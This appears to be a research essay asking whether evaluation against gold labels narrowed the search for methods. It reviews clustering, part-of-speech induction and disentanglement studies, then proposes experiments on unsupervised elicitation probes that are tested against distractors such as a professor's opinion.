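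Researchers kept scoring clusters against labels after the criticism. Nine years later, *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) used a simple artificial dataset to show again that labels that don't match the natural groups can make a misleading algorithm look superior. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (2026) reviews the many measures researchers still use for this.

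Scoring against gold labels is reasonable when the labels match the purpose. *An Information-Theoretic External Cluster-Validity Measure* (2013) acknowledges a weakness in external measures but considers them usually the most reliable when labels are available. *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off* (2026) deals with recovering a given set of classes, for which class labels are plainly the right standard.

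von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, made this their main point. They argued that nobody can judge a clustering method without knowing why the user wants clusters and what will happen to them afterwards. They proposed a taxonomy of clustering problems in place of the search for one algorithm that is best for everything. For elicitation, this would mean judging methods for training chatbots separately from methods for detecting crimes that nobody can recognise. Canavan and colleagues give similar advice when they ask developers to use test data that contain the difficulties of the most important applications.

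#### Parts of speech

Part-of-speech induction tries to sort words into classes such as nouns and verbs without labelled examples. Researchers compare the results with tags that linguists assigned by hand. But *Review of Unsupervised POS Tagging and Its Implications on Language Acquisition* (Dickson, 2023) explains that linguists struggle to define these classes and disagree about how finely to divide them.

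The tags made it easy to rank systems by score. The Association for Computational Linguistics' results page, *POS Induction (State of the art)*, lists a 2003 system at 71.2 per cent and a 2012 system at 80.2 per cent. But in *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction*, Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman (2010) found little agreement on how to evaluate such systems, and many papers compared their own system with only one or two others. When they tested seven systems from nearly 20 years of work, some of the oldest and simplest did surprisingly well. They also noted that most of the systems had been developed and tested on text from the *Wall Street Journal*.

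Many years of work on one dataset brought modest progress, which looks like an effect of narrowing. It could also mean that the early systems had already found most of what one can learn about word classes from unlabelled text. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues responded by using several measures and by testing the systems on other languages, which shows whether an improvement is specific to English newspaper text.

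Scoring against the tags may also have penalised systems for grouping words by meaning. The tags record only grammatical classes, while unsupervised systems tend to pick up meaning as well, according to a passage, apparently from the same paper, that a reader copied to the annotation service Hypothesis (2016). A system that put the days of the week in their own class would have found a real pattern but would still not have matched the tags.

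Researchers who study how children learn language kept one method despite its poor score for completeness, because they also considered whether a child could plausibly use it. In 2003, Mintz proposed that children group words that fill the gap in the same frequent frame, such as "you … it". Dickson reports that the resulting groups are accurate in English but far from complete, because the method produces many small groups of nouns or verbs where the hand-made tags have one large class. Researchers reinterpreted these small groups as a first step that children later build on. The method is simple enough for a child's memory, and experiments suggest that infants of about 12 months notice such frames.

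#### Disentanglement

Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to one about disentangled representations, which separate the causes of variation in the data. For photographs, one number might record an object's shape and another its colour. Researchers had proposed many unsupervised methods for learning such representations, along with measures of success. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) found that nobody had properly challenged them.

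Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. They then trained more than 12,000 models. The methods achieved the properties that their training objectives encouraged, but there seemed to be no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. Greater disentanglement also did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement did not always agree.

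Unsupervised elicitation would have needed assumptions under any yardstick, although better tests might have revealed this sooner. This supports the view that it keeps finding salient features more because the problem is hard than because scoring against gold labels narrowed the search.

Locatello and colleagues asked researchers to state their assumptions and any hidden supervision, demonstrate concrete benefits, and test on several datasets. Their paper won a best paper award at a major machine-learning conference, according to a 2019 blog post with the same title, *Challenging common assumptions in the unsupervised learning of disentangled representations*. Some later research followed their advice. The publications listed in Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), include work on whether disentanglement helps with fairness and abstract visual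 reasoning, and on how well it transfers to realistic settings.

### How a discarded method could provide evidence

The most direct test would be to collect elicitation methods that researchers tried and abandoned, then run them alongside the published ones on ordinary questions and questions with distractors. If difficulty is the whole explanation, the abandoned methods should mostly do badly on both. If scoring against gold labels narrowed the search, some should resemble probe B, scoring lower than the published methods on ordinary questions but higher on questions with distractors.

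If researchers tested enough abandoned methods, one or two would do well by luck. They could guard against this by choosing the methods that do best when the distractor is the professor's opinion, then testing only those with political leaning as the distractor. They would also have to check that a method had not kept its accuracy by responding weakly to everything, since a probe that is right 52 per cent of the time with or without a distractor is too inaccurate to be useful.

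An easier version of the test can be run without any abandoned methods. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where CCS does best on ordinary maths problems, but CCS might be least affected by the professor's opinion at a different layer. Anyone with the data could score every layer both ways. If the two rankings differed substantially, that would show that choosing by gold labels can discard a better option, at least within one method.

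Researchers could run a controlled experiment using AI agents that search for elicitation methods. Two groups of agents would start with the same models, suggestions and computing budget. One group would see its score on ordinary questions, and the other would see its lowest score across several distractors. Researchers would then test both groups' methods on distractors that neither had seen. If the second group found better methods, the scoring would be the only systematic difference that could explain it.

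That experiment would show how a yardstick can affect a search, but not how it affected elicitation researchers after 2022. That would require records from the time, such as a draft, a code history or an email, showing that someone abandoned a method because it scored poorly against gold labels. If the same method later did well on distractors its inventor had never seen, this would be a documented case of a researcher discarding a useful method because of the yardstick.
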